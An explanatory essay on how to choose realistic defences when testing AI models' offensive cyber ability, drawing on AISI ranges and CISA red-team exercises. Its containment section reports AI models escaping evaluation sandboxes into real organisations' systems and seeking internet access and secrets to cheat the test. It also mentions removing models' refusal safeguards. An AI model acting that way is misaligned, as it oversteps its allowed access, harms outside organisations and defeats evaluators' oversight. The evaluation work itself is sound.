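# Choosing realistic defender conditions when evaluating offensive cyber capability

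## What a defender condition is

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network. However, the simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off a security alert. AISI could therefore say that Mythos Preview was able to attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but not whether it could attack well-defended ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, includes the same caveat.

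The caveat describes part of a *defender condition*, which is the full set of defences in a test, from the age of the software to whether anyone is monitoring the network. Every test of attacking ability has one, even if its designers gave it no thought, and the result depends on it. A model that takes over a neglected network in an afternoon may fail to break into a bank's. Evaluators therefore have to choose the defences as carefully as the tasks, and tell readers what those defences were.

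### Offensive cyber evaluations

An offensive cyber evaluation tests how well an AI model can attack computer systems. A language model only produces text, so the testers connect it to a scaffold, a program that runs the model's commands and returns the output after each one. They give this agent a goal, such as copying data out of a protected database, a set of security tools, and a budget in hours or tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the set-up for The Last Ones, the simulated company network in AISI's April test. The agent had the tools in Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, some additional tools, and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. When the record of an attempt grew too long for the model to handle, the software condensed it.

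The token budget affects the score. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and expected it to do better with a larger budget. For the short tasks in its July comparison, AISI allowed five attempts of 2.5 million tokens each.

Those short tasks resemble capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), self-contained hacking puzzles that a model solves by finding a hidden string called a flag. The Last Ones is a cyber range, a simulated network of several machines in which the model must complete an attack that has many linked steps.

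### How an intrusion proceeds

Most of the work in attacking an organisation comes after the break-in. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a public catalogue called ATT&CK that sorts attackers' actions by purpose. The attacker gathers information about the target, assembles resources, gets into the network, runs malicious code there and tries to keep access. The attacker then seeks higher permissions, steals passwords or other credentials, and uses them to move from one machine to the next (lateral movement). Throughout, the attacker may try to look like an ordinary user and disable security software. Finally, the attacker does the intended harm, for example by copying data out or shutting something down. Real attackers skip some of these stages and repeat others.

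Few tests cover the whole attack sequence. AISI's ranges begin after the attacker has gained network access, so a high score on them doesn't show whether a model can gain that access itself. Ranges without detection also don't test hiding, because a noisy attack scores as well as a quiet one, and this can make a model look more capable than it is. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on short network-attack tasks but only 52% on evasion tasks, where the older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 51%. A range without detection would not reveal this weakness at evasion.

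### The vocabulary of defence

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) definition of *vulnerability* includes weaknesses in procedures and internal controls as well as in the system itself, so a password shared by five people counts as a vulnerability, just as a programming error does. An exploit is code, or a series of inputs, that uses a vulnerability to get something the attacker wants, such as control of the machine.

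Software makers issue fixes, called patches, for the flaws they learn about, and patching means installing them. Once a flaw is public, it is a known vulnerability, or "n-day". TechTarget's *zero-day vulnerability* describes a zero-day as a flaw that attackers exploit before the maker can identify and patch it, and NIST's *zero day attack* likewise specifies that the flaw was previously unknown. Patching removes known flaws but not zero-days, so testing against fully patched systems helps to distinguish a model that can only exploit published flaws from one that finds new ones.

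Many weaknesses come from poor settings rather than errors in the code. For example, someone may have left a default account open or given an ordinary user far too many permissions. Hardening, in the narrow sense, means correcting these settings. Writers often call a whole network "hardened" when its owners have both patched and configured it to remove known weaknesses, but how far the owners went varies a good deal between sources.

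Segmentation divides a network into zones and restricts the traffic between them, so that a break-in on a receptionist's computer does not give the intruder access to the payroll server. Endpoint protection is software on each computer that looks for malicious activity and blocks it or raises an alert. A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors and handles these alerts. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial authorities, regards a SOC as an essential function of many financial institutions. Incident response is what an organisation does after it notices an attack, which may include disconnecting machines, cancelling stolen passwords, removing the intruder and repairing the damage.

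### What a test measures

With these terms one can write down the quantity that an offensive cyber evaluation estimates:

P(success | model, tools and budget, starting access, defender condition)

The vertical bar means "given", so the expression is the probability that an attack reaches its goal given a particular model, tools, budget, starting access and set of defences. Starting access describes whether the attacker begins outside the network, with a foothold inside it, or with working credentials. Testers estimate the probability by deciding what counts as a success, running the attack several times, and counting the successes.

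A score is incomplete without the defender condition, which can greatly change the result. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested an AI attacker on simulated networks, first alone and then with AI agents defending the same machines. On one network of 6 machines and another of 30, the attacker captured every flag when it was alone and none against the most effective defensive arrangement. Reporting either figure by itself as "the model's success rate" would mislead.

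Suppose that a fraction *w* of the organisations a policymaker worries about resemble the undefended networks in that experiment, and that the rest resemble the defended ones. The attacker's success rate across all of them is

*w* × 1 + (1 − *w*) × 0 = *w*

Across real organisations, an attack's overall success rate is the average of its rates under each defender condition, weighted by how common each condition is. A test under one condition measures only one of those rates, and its attack runs don't show how common any condition is. Many tests measure the rate against weak defenders. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe conventional ranges as places where vulnerable machines sit idle, services run unpatched and nothing changes unless the attacker changes it.

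### The five parts of a defender condition

A defender condition has five parts: patching, hardening, network layout, detection and response. An organisation can be strong in one and weak in another. The table gives a weak and a strong setting for each part, alongside the settings in Zero Energy, the hardest range for which AISI had published results by December 2026. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this range has stronger controls than The Last Ones and no planted path (a route to the goal that the designers deliberately left open). The details of its defences come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

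| Part | Weak setting | Strong setting | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Published flaws left open for months or years | Fixes installed within days of release | Patched to a baseline from before September 2026 |
| Hardening | Default passwords, needless services, broad permissions | Only necessary services, minimal permissions, protected credentials | Single sign-on, signed or encrypted internal traffic; Credential Guard off |
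| Network layout | Any machine can reach any other | Separate zones with few controlled crossings | Separate corporate, management and research domains; a dedicated workstation for administrators |
| Detection | No alerts and no useful logs | Endpoint protection, central logs and a SOC | Automated endpoint protection, no SOC |
| Response | Nobody acts while the attack is under way | People or AI agents isolate machines and cancel stolen credentials | None, human or AI |

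No single word such as "strong" or "weak" fits the last column, because the network layout is careful but response is missing altogether. AISI also didn't choose every setting for its realism. Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets, was off because it worked badly with the range's layers of virtual machines. Starting access also differed from the plan. Zorz reports that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Readers need to know the condition the model actually met, which may differ from the design.

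A defender can detect an attack quickly and still fail to respond effectively. In one of the company scenarios that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran, a small defending model noticed the attacker ten times faster than a leading model did. It then failed to replace the stolen credentials and locked itself out, and the attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender. A test description that mentions only "an active defender" would not show that detection succeeded but the response failed.

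AISI's April caveat concerns the same two parts. "Defensive tooling" mostly refers to detection, and "active defenders" are people or AI agents who watch the network and respond during the attack. The missing alert penalty is a scoring rule that would lower the attacker's score for actions likely to raise an alert. It would give stealth some value in a test even if nobody is there to respond.

Two findings about GPT-6 Astra seem to conflict because both use the word "hardened" without explaining it. The model solved Zero Energy, which Zorz calls a hardened network, in every completed run. Irregular found that the model's capabilities did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". Both findings can be true if the targets had different settings, and the budgets or starting access may also have differed. The word "hardened" alone is not enough to explain the different results.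 OpenAI also uses it in a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer's safety framework calls for stricter safeguards. It defines its "Critical" cyber level partly by attacks on "hardened targets".

### Target defences, model safeguards and test containment

A model can fail at an attack for reasons unrelated to the target, such as its developer's safeguards against misuse. These include training the model to refuse harmful requests, screening traffic with automatic classifiers, monitoring accounts and banning users. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates describe an attacker's access to the model's abilities, not how well a network would withstand an attack, so they belong with the model in the expression above.

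The distinction matters because a refusal and a well-configured network both show up as a failed attempt, and a refusal may be much easier to get around. When the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, AISI tried again a few times. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can often reverse its refusal training. Testers who want to know what a model can do therefore often switch off its safeguards. AISI did this for Zero Energy, and cautions in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged, as in public deployment.

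Containment measures, such as isolated networks and limits on internet access, keep the agent inside the test and protect outsiders who never agreed to take part. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, treats the evaluation environment as a security boundary in its own right and compares two sets of failures disclosed in 2026. OpenAI ran an evaluation without its usual classifiers and allowed network access only through an internal gateway for software packages, but the agents still reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Anthropic's case, an outside supplier's CTF environment had a live internet connection, although the instructions described it as an offline simulation, and models got into the systems of real organisations in three incidents. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, adds Google and Meta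 to the companies whose models reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

Those organisations had their own defences, but nobody had chosen those defences as a test condition, and breaking into the organisations does not show how well the model would have done against the simulated target. An escape can also distort the score. According to Siddik, the OpenAI models looked for internet access and secret information to cheat the evaluation. A model that finds the answer outside the range is scored as successful without having beaten any of the defences inside it.

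## Deciding which defenders the result should represent

An evaluator has to write down the claim that the test must support before choosing realistic defences. For example, "this model can take over a rural water utility" and "this model cannot take over a large bank" require different simulated networks. A test environment's *reference defender* is the kind of real organisation it represents, and the result applies only to organisations that resemble it.

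Showing that a model cannot beat a given network also takes more evidence than showing that it can. One clean success is enough to show that it can, but failures only set an upper limit on its success rate, and that limit falls slowly as attempts are added. A model that fails all ten attempts might still have a success rate of 26%, because an attacker with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. Anyone who claims that a model cannot beat some class of organisation should run many attempts and state the highest success rate that the failures do not rule out.

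### What success and failure show

A result is informative if a strong model and a weaker one would perform very differently on the same target. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model is highly or only moderately capable, and that the two kinds of model succeed at the hypothetical rates below.

| Target | Highly capable model succeeds | Moderately capable model succeeds | A success favours "highly capable" by | A failure favours "moderately capable" by |
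|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99% | 90% | 1.1 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Well defended | 50% | 2% | 25 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

Each ratio is the chance of the outcome for one kind of model divided by its chance for the other. Both kinds usually beat the undefended target, so a success there barely helps tell them apart, while a failure is strong evidence of low ability. A success against the well-defended target is strong evidence of high ability, but a failure there is only weak evidence of low ability, because even the highly capable model fails half the time.

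The 10-to-1 figure holds only if the testers gave the model a fair chance. Suppose a third of all runs fail for reasons unrelated to hacking skill, such as a crashed tool or a token limit that is too low. The highly capable model then fails 34% of its runs and the moderately capable one 40%, so the ratio drops from 10 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1. Mythos Preview ran into a token limit of this kind in AISI's tests. Testers who want to use failure on an easy range as evidence of low ability should raise the token budget until extra tokens stop helping, fix the tools, and try giving the model hints. If it still fails, low ability is the most likely explanation.

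Failure against strong defences is harder to interpret, even when the attackers are human experts. In 2022 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran a red-team exercise, an authorised attack on an organisation's live systems, at the request of a large infrastructure operator whose security it described as "mature" (CISA, 2023). The team got in, moved between sites and came close to the most sensitive business systems, but reached neither of the two it was targeting. According to CISA, multifactor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity at login, stopped the team at one system, and the team ran out of time to carry out a workable plan for the other. Both attempts would be scored as failures, although a single control caused one and the length of the exercise caused the other. Neither shows that the operator could have stopped a patient attacker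 who found a way around MFA.

Success against strong defences is good evidence only if the defences were working and the attack had to get past them. The misconfigured router in Zero Energy is the kind of fault to look for. Success against strong defenders suggests success against weaker ones only if the rest of the test is the same. A model that beats a well-run office network would probably beat the same network with its monitoring switched off. It might still struggle with the old industrial equipment at a badly run factory, because attacking that equipment is a different task.

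### Two organisations under the same attack

Real organisations vary far more than the words "weak" and "strong" suggest. On 25 August 2026, CISA published advisory AA26-237A, *A Tale of Two SOCs*, about two red-team exercises it had run at the same time with similar methods. The targets, which CISA did not name, were a government organisation and a water and wastewater utility. In *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt*, Starks (2026) notes that organisations volunteer for these tests and that CISA rarely publishes the results.

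At the government organisation, the team sent phishing emails (messages that trick the recipient into letting an attacker in) from an internal address and gained control of several workstations. It then took over the domain, the central system that manages accounts and permissions across a Windows network, and reached sensitive business systems and cloud services. Nobody at the organisation noticed the intrusion, and the team learned why by reading the security operations centre's email. The organisation's security tools had raised alerts of low and medium severity, but thousands of false alarms from ordinary business activity, many of them rated more serious, hid the real ones.

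According to ComplianceHub (2026), which quotes the advisory at length, the organisation had several SOCs and more than one endpoint protection product. But the SOCs couldn't see each other's data, and analysts had limited authority to act. In one case, analysts discussed a genuine alert in a chat, couldn't work out who owned the system, and closed the alert as a false positive.

At the water utility, three employees clicked on a malicious link. Each click produced a medium-severity alert, and the SOC cut the workstations off from the network in 2, 10 and 20 minutes. CISA then gave up on getting in unnoticed and switched to an "assume breach" exercise, in which insiders who knew about the test gave the team the access it would have had if the defenders had missed the first attack.

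The team then took over the domain and reached business systems and the cloud. Defenders caught it again at a gateway machine between the office network and the industrial control systems. The gateway had no outbound internet access, so the team's software couldn't connect back to its operators, and the SOC isolated the machine. An automated alert also led staff to block a cloud account that the team had taken over. Even so, WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that the team reached the cloud email of every employee. The utility had stored system passwords in plain text and left some accounts without MFA.

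Press accounts of the exercises differ. According to Starks's headline, the water sector passed, while Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, reports that both organisations lost full control of their domains. Both accounts are accurate because they describe attacks that began with different levels of access. When the team attacked the utility from outside, it lost all three of its footholds within 20 minutes, but it took control of the domain when it started from a foothold that insiders had provided.

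This matters for AI tests that, like AISI's, start inside the network. If a range copied this utility but gave the attacker a foothold and had nobody watching, it would leave out the stage at which the utility did best. The utility would also look much like the government organisation, since an attacker could take over either organisation's domain.

### A federal agency in 2023

An earlier CISA exercise suggests that the government organisation's failure was not an isolated case. In early 2023 CISA began an unannounced exercise against a large federal agency, imitating a hostile state's hackers (advisory AA24-193A, published in 2024). The exercise lasted about eight months, and for the first five the agency's defenders didn't find CISA's team. According to CISA, they still did not appear to be investigating when the team told the SOC what it was doing.

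The team first got in through a web server with a known flaw that the agency had left unpatched for three months. CISA immediately reported the flaw to its contacts at the agency, which then took over two weeks to install the fix. In the meantime, an unknown outsider exploited the same flaw.

This route gave the team full control of a group of servers running the Solaris operating system. The team couldn't cross into the Windows part of the network because it had no working credentials there. If the exercise had tested only that route, CISA might have recorded that the division between the two parts held. But the team also sent phishing emails, and one gave it access to the Windows network, where it found administrators' passwords in an unprotected file and took over the domain. The team later showed that it could cross from Solaris to Windows once it had Windows credentials, so the network's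 layout offered little resistance beyond the need for those credentials.

The agency had some working defences. Its identity management system blocked several common ways of misusing stolen credentials, and the team had to work around it. Endpoint protection caught and quarantined some of the team's tools, including the first phishing payload, but staff did not always read those alerts as part of their daily procedures. Monitoring also missed 8 gigabytes of traffic that a fault in the team's software sent out of the network in one afternoon. System administrators noticed something odd and investigated it for weeks without the SOC's knowledge.

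| | Government organisation, 2026 | Water utility, 2026 | Federal agency, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First way in | Phishing from an internal address | Phishing; later, access given by insiders | Unpatched web server; separately, phishing |
| Did tools raise alerts? | Yes, hidden among thousands of false alarms | Yes, medium severity | Yes, but staff did not always read them |
| Time to contain the first foothold | Never contained | 2, 10 and 20 minutes | Not contained in five months |
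| Furthest point reached | Domain, business systems, cloud | The same, but only after insiders gave access | Domain, most sensitive servers, a partner organisation |

All three organisations had endpoint protection that raised alerts, but only the utility's staff acted on them in time. WaterISAC attributes this to the staff knowing what normal activity looked like and having the authority to act quickly, and says a bigger budget was not the reason. ComplianceHub argues that the government organisation could have passed an audit, since an auditor would have found monitoring tools, a written process and records of reviewed alerts. An evaluator who copies an organisation's list of security products into a range can make the same mistake as the auditor, because the range will include the products but won't reflect whether anyone responds to their alerts.

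### What a few cases can show

The 2026 pair shows that two organisations facing similar attacks can respond at very different speeds. It also shows that an evaluator can't assume a water utility is a weak defender or that a SOC will detect an attack.

Two organisations are too few to show how common either kind is. One of them detected the attack, and even in a random sample that result would fit a true share of detecting organisations anywhere from about 1% to 99%. The sample was also not random, because organisations that ask CISA to test their defences probably care more about security than most, and CISA chooses which results to publish. The federal exercise avoids the bias from volunteering, because CISA may test federal agencies without their permission, but it adds only one case.

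WaterISAC's explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't isolate it as the cause because the two organisations also differed in staffing, structure, settings and the volume of false alarms. The attackers were also human professionals who adapted their methods to avoid notice. An AI agent might be noisier, and so might have set off alerts that even the government organisation's analysts would have read.

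### Building a reference defender from field data

An evaluator needs to know how defences vary across a population before saying that a range represents "typical" organisations. The evaluator first chooses the population, such as British hospitals or American banks above a certain size. For each of the five parts of the defender condition, the evaluator then looks at how real practice varies and picks a level to represent, such as the median or the best tenth. The chosen settings must also make sense together, because a network with a bank's monitoring and a small town hall's patching may not resemble any real organisation.

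Field data come mainly from incident-response records, surveys and red-team exercises, and each source is biased in its own way. Incident-response firms see intrusions that somebody eventually found, at organisations that called for help. Surveys cover far more organisations but usually record only whether a control exists, and the government organisation in CISA's exercise could have reported having most of the controls. Red-team exercises test whether controls work, but only at a few organisations.

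Detection time is especially easy to misread because an average that covers only detected intrusions makes defenders look faster than they are. A dataset of intrusions that defenders discovered themselves would include the three at the water utility, which took just under 11 minutes to detect on average. It would leave out the federal agency, where five months had passed without discovery, and the government organisation, which never noticed its intrusion. An analyst should count such cases as "longer than the period observed" rather than drop them. A reference defender based on a published average that leaves them out will be too alert.

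Evidence points to wide gaps in basic controls, including at some well-resourced organisations. In the 2026 exercises, neither organisation had a process for cancelling stolen access tokens, which keep a user signed in to a cloud service. Neither restricted the conditions under which software accounts could sign in to the cloud, and ComplianceHub quotes CISA as saying that CISA's red team has never seen an organisation that does. At the federal agency, two powerful accounts had kept the same passwords for more than eight years, almost any server could reach almost any other machine, and some logs were kept for only 60 to 90 days, less than the time the red team went unnoticed. CISA (2024) describes another infrastructure operator where a red team reached the domain's central server and a dashboard for industrial equipment.

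Smaller organisations often have less. According to ComplianceHub, the United States has tens of thousands of water systems, most of them small and many without dedicated IT staff. Federal law requires systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and plan for emergencies, but not to adopt any particular security control. Geller (2026), in *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*, counts rural water utilities among the country's most vulnerable infrastructure operators. The utility in CISA's exercise would therefore represent its sector poorly.

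An evaluator could use this evidence to sketch three reference defenders. The weak one is a small utility with old software, shared passwords and nobody reading alerts. The middle one is a large organisation like the federal agency, with endpoint protection, a SOC and some working identity controls, but it patches slowly and often misses what its tools report. The strong one has staff who isolate a suspicious machine within 20 minutes, and has fixed the stored passwords and missing MFA that let CISA's team through at the utility. These profiles are plausible, but they are drawn from individual cases. To call the middle one "typical", an evaluator would need survey data showing that most organisations in the chosen population resemble it.

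### The case for a weak baseline

One argument for testing against weak defenders is that AI-assisted attackers are already succeeding against them. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks", software built for authorised security testing that lets AI agents carry out attacks. Attackers were running these frameworks on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers.

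None of the weaknesses the agents exploited was new, and the NCSC said that established good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agents' advantages were speed, low cost and thoroughness. An exposed key that might once have gone unnoticed for years could now be found in minutes. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, making a similar point about incidents in general, that many significant ones are possible "because the fundamentals are not in place".

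If most victims lack basic defences, a range with unpatched services and default passwords is realistic for them, and it may also be realistic for some organisations that appear better defended. The NCSC found the frameworks noisy and easy to detect, but an easily detected attack only fails if somebody responds to the alert. At the water utility, a noisy agent would probably have lost its foothold in minutes. At the government organisation, a test that left out detection might have predicted the outcome quite well. The NCSC also warned that future frameworks may be quieter.

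### The case for a strong baseline

The argument for testing against strong defenders is that attacks on the systems they protect could do the most harm. Taking down a national payment system or a large power grid could hurt millions of people, while robbing a small firm hurts mainly that firm, and the operators of such large systems usually spend heavily on security. These systems also attract capable attackers, and Horne attributed 75% of cyberattacks on UK infrastructure to hostile states. A model that can defeat a well-run SOC might help those states a great deal, whereas one that can only beat neglected networks gives them little that they don't already have.

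Weak ranges are also much less useful than they were for comparing the best models. Now that Mythos Preview has beaten AISI's undefended network, another success on a similar network no longer shows whether a model is very capable or extremely capable.

However, systems whose failure would cause grave harm are not always well defended. A town's water supply is critical infrastructure, but a poorly resourced rural utility may run it. CISA's advisory appeared after a month of reports about attackers targeting water facilities across the United States. An evaluator concerned with severe harm should therefore look up how well the relevant targets defend themselves.

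A simple calculation shows how the two arguments fit together. Let *a* be the number of attacks a year on a class of organisation, *p* the share that succeed, and *h* the damage that each success does. The expected yearly damage is

Σ *a* × *p* × *h*

where the sum runs over all classes of organisation. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers make 1,000 attempts on weak organisations, succeed in half and do 1 unit of damage each time. They also make 10 attempts on strong ones, succeed in 5% and do 1,000 units each time. Each class then contributes 500 units. A new model that adds ten percentage points to both success rates adds 100 units of damage among weak organisations and 1,000 among strong ones. On these figures, a test against strong defenders tells a policymaker more about the damage the model could add.

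AI can change the number of attempts as well as the success rate. If cheap agents let attackers make ten times as many attempts on weak organisations, damage there rises from 500 units to 5,000 even with no improvement in skill. That is close to what the NCSC described in November, when it wrote of familiar weaknesses and tools being used faster and more cheaply. A range measures *p*, but to estimate *a*, an evaluator needs the cost of each attempt and evidence about how many attackers would use the model. No choice of defences in the range can provide that evidence about attackers.

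Evaluators should test against at least two reference defenders, one weak and one strong. The weak defender is best for ruling out danger, because a model that fails against it despite ample help is unlikely to threaten anyone better defended. Success against the strong defender is the best evidence that a model is exceptionally dangerous. An average of the two would describe few real organisations. It would describe even fewer over time if the NCSC was right to predict, in May 2025, a growing divide over the following two years between organisations that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and those that fall behind.

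### How AI is changing defence

Any reference defender goes out of date, and AI may be speeding this up on the defenders' side as well. Martin reported in September 2026 that software makers had issued patches at record rates over the summer. Diligent organisations can therefore close more holes, but those that don't install the patches gain nothing, and attackers can use each new patch to learn about a flaw and look for it on unpatched machines.

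Defenders have been slower to let AI act by itself. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely for two reasons. First, an attacker's agent gets a clear signal when an exploit works, whereas a defender's agent often can't tell whether it has succeeded. Second, a failed attack does the attacker little harm, but a mistaken defensive action can cause the kind of damage an attacker wants. For example, a bad firewall rule may shut down part of the business it was meant to protect. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

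Chismon recommended starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts. The NCSC's framework for deciding what else to automate is based on how far an action reaches, how much it affects, how critical the system is, how predictable the action is and whether it can be undone. By these criteria, disconnecting a receptionist's laptop is a much better candidate for automation than changing the rules on a company's main firewall. The NCSC is building a system called Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. However, Chismon said organisations could not yet rely on AI agents for defence.

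A range with autonomous AI defenders therefore represents, for now, a few early adopters or a possible future. The experiment by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues shows what such defence might achieve, but most attackers in 2026 would not have faced it.

Pressure on human teams is growing. Jones (2026), in *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response*, reports a warning from researchers at Palo Alto Networks that security teams will have to change how they are organised. The company sells security services, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but CISA's exercises are consistent with it. At the federal agency, response times improved measurably once the red team began working with the defenders and made reading alerts part of the daily routine. The agency also removed more than 30% of its service accounts (accounts that software uses) and rebuilt whole groups of servers.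 The agency had therefore changed since the test by the time CISA published its findings, so an evaluator who models a range on the advisory should label it with the year of the exercise, 2023.

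## Choosing between capture-the-flag tasks, cyber ranges and red-team exercises

After choosing a reference defender, an evaluator decides whether to represent it with a capture-the-flag task, a cyber range or a red-team exercise, listed here from least to most realistic. The more realistic formats can include more of the defences that attackers meet in practice, but they cost more, are harder to repeat and expose more people to harm.

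| | Capture-the-flag task | Cyber range | Red-team exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defences it can represent | Patching and hardening of one machine, perhaps with a malware scanner | Patching, hardening, layout, detection and response, if the designers build them | The same five, as the organisation really runs them, unless staff agree to hold back |
| What success means | The model has a particular skill | The model can link many steps on a network like this one | The attacker beat this organisation's defences at this time |
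| Repeatability | Very high | High, if every run starts from a clean copy | Low, because systems change and staff learn |
| Cost | Often a few dollars or less per run | Months of expert work to build, then tens or hundreds of dollars per run | Weeks or months of skilled work for every exercise |
| Human comparison | Easy, since many people can try the same puzzle | Slow, so designers often estimate the human time | Direct, but with few participants |
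| Risk to outsiders | Low without internet access | Low without internet access | High, because real people depend on the systems |

### Capture-the-flag tasks and saturation

The research organisation RAND gave people a set of capture-the-flag challenges, eight hours, and the help of leading chatbots from August 2025. Most struggled, and even participants with technical backgrounds almost never solved the harder challenges. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then tried the same challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when processes hung.

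The later study used newer models than the first, and its agent could run commands itself, whereas a chatbot could only advise a person. The results don't show how much each change contributed, but a novice who can install the agent benefits from both.

Sperisen and colleagues also conclude that novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already. CTFs alone are weak evidence for this, because every CTF has a solution and nobody defends it. The NCSC's November report of AI agents exploiting familiar weaknesses in real organisations is better evidence.

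AISI's harder CTFs show a similar jump. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, AISI reported that Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

A set of tasks is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, so their scores no longer separate them. Suppose one model solves 98% of tasks of a certain kind and another solves 99.8%. The second fails a tenth as often, which could matter a great deal in a long attack. On a set of 40 such tasks, the weaker model would get a perfect score about 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰), and the stronger one about 92% of the time. A perfect score is therefore only about twice as likely from the stronger model as from the weaker one.

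Saturation also makes progress hard to track. Researchers often summarise a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a set success rate. Calculating one requires tasks that the model fails. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI's researchers said that without a cap on tokens, success rates would be too high for reliable estimates. Because the cap holds the models back, the estimates understate what they could do with more tokens.

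CTFs are still useful for isolating a skill, which can help explain a failure in another evaluation. In April 2026, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, an AISI range built around industrial control equipment. AISI pointed out that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure was little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment. A few CTFs using only that equipment could have shown whether it could. A newer version of Mythos has since solved the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

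Evaluators can also write new CTFs for the skills that models still lack. Irregular's short network-attack tasks were too easy to measure further improvement in GPT-6 Astra, but its evasion tasks still challenged the model.

### From single skills to linked steps

A model may have every skill an attack needs and still fail to carry it out. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* therefore tests models at three levels. A task tests one action, such as adjusting a piece of code. A path is a sequence of actions along one branch of an attack tree, a diagram of an attacker's possible routes and what each requires. A campaign offers several routes, along with obstacles and incomplete information. Irregular reports that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in order or recover from their own mistakes.

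Recovering from mistakes matters in a long attack. If an attack has 20 steps and the model has a 95% chance of completing each, it completes all 20 only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If it notices every failure and gets one more independent try at that step, it completes the attack 95% of the time. Separate CTFs provide little evidence about recovery because a mistake in one puzzle never affects the next.

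### How a cyber range works

Many evaluators, including Irregular with CyScenarioBench, keep their ranges private so that the solutions don't end up in a model's training data, but this means outsiders can't inspect the defences. By contrast, *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) publishes both its test environments and the software that runs them.

AgentCyberRange has two parts. The first tests attacks on 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities. Of those vulnerabilities, 56 were already public, 18 were previously undisclosed, and the designers planted the other 36. The second part tests what an attacker does after getting in. Its 8 ranges contain 156 internal machines in total, and each range has 15 to 23 machines spread over several connected networks.

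Only 43 of the 156 machines lie on an attack path. The other 113 are decoys, so an agent has to work out which machines are worth attacking. Liu and colleagues found that agents did this badly, wasting many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness. A CTF would not expose this problem, because the setup of a CTF implies that there is something to find. Some of the ranges also have antivirus software or an AI defender that reacts to suspicious activity.

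Every run needs a fresh copy of the network. AgentCyberRange's software creates an isolated copy of the attacking machine and the targets, checks that the targets are ready, and cleans up afterwards. Without this step, a model can benefit from an earlier model's work. In RAND's retest, one model saved time and money by using the progress a different model had made on the same target. An evaluator who doesn't notice this will credit the second model with the first one's work. The second model also, in effect, starts with better access than the test description states.

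The software then checks each claimed success. For an attack on a database, it puts a random string in the database and tests whether the agent's attack can read it. It also checks that the attack used the expected weak point. On the internal networks, the agent must leave a marker file on each machine it takes over, and on some machines the file must go in a folder reserved for the administrator. Partial successes therefore count, and an agent can't earn points just by claiming it got in.

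These checks can understate a model's ability to find new flaws, which is what an evaluator most needs to know about when the target is well patched. The software compares each attack with a list of expected weak points, so finding a flaw that isn't on the list doesn't raise the score. During the tests, agents found real vulnerabilities that the designers hadn't known about, including one in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images with AI.

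OpenAI's GPT-5.5, using the company's coding agent, Codex, performed best in the study. On average, it exploited 16.1% of the web vulnerabilities and completed 31.7% of the tasks on internal networks. More concrete hints raised those figures to 33.0% and 46.3%. These scores are low by the standards of December 2026, when newer models had beaten Zero Energy.

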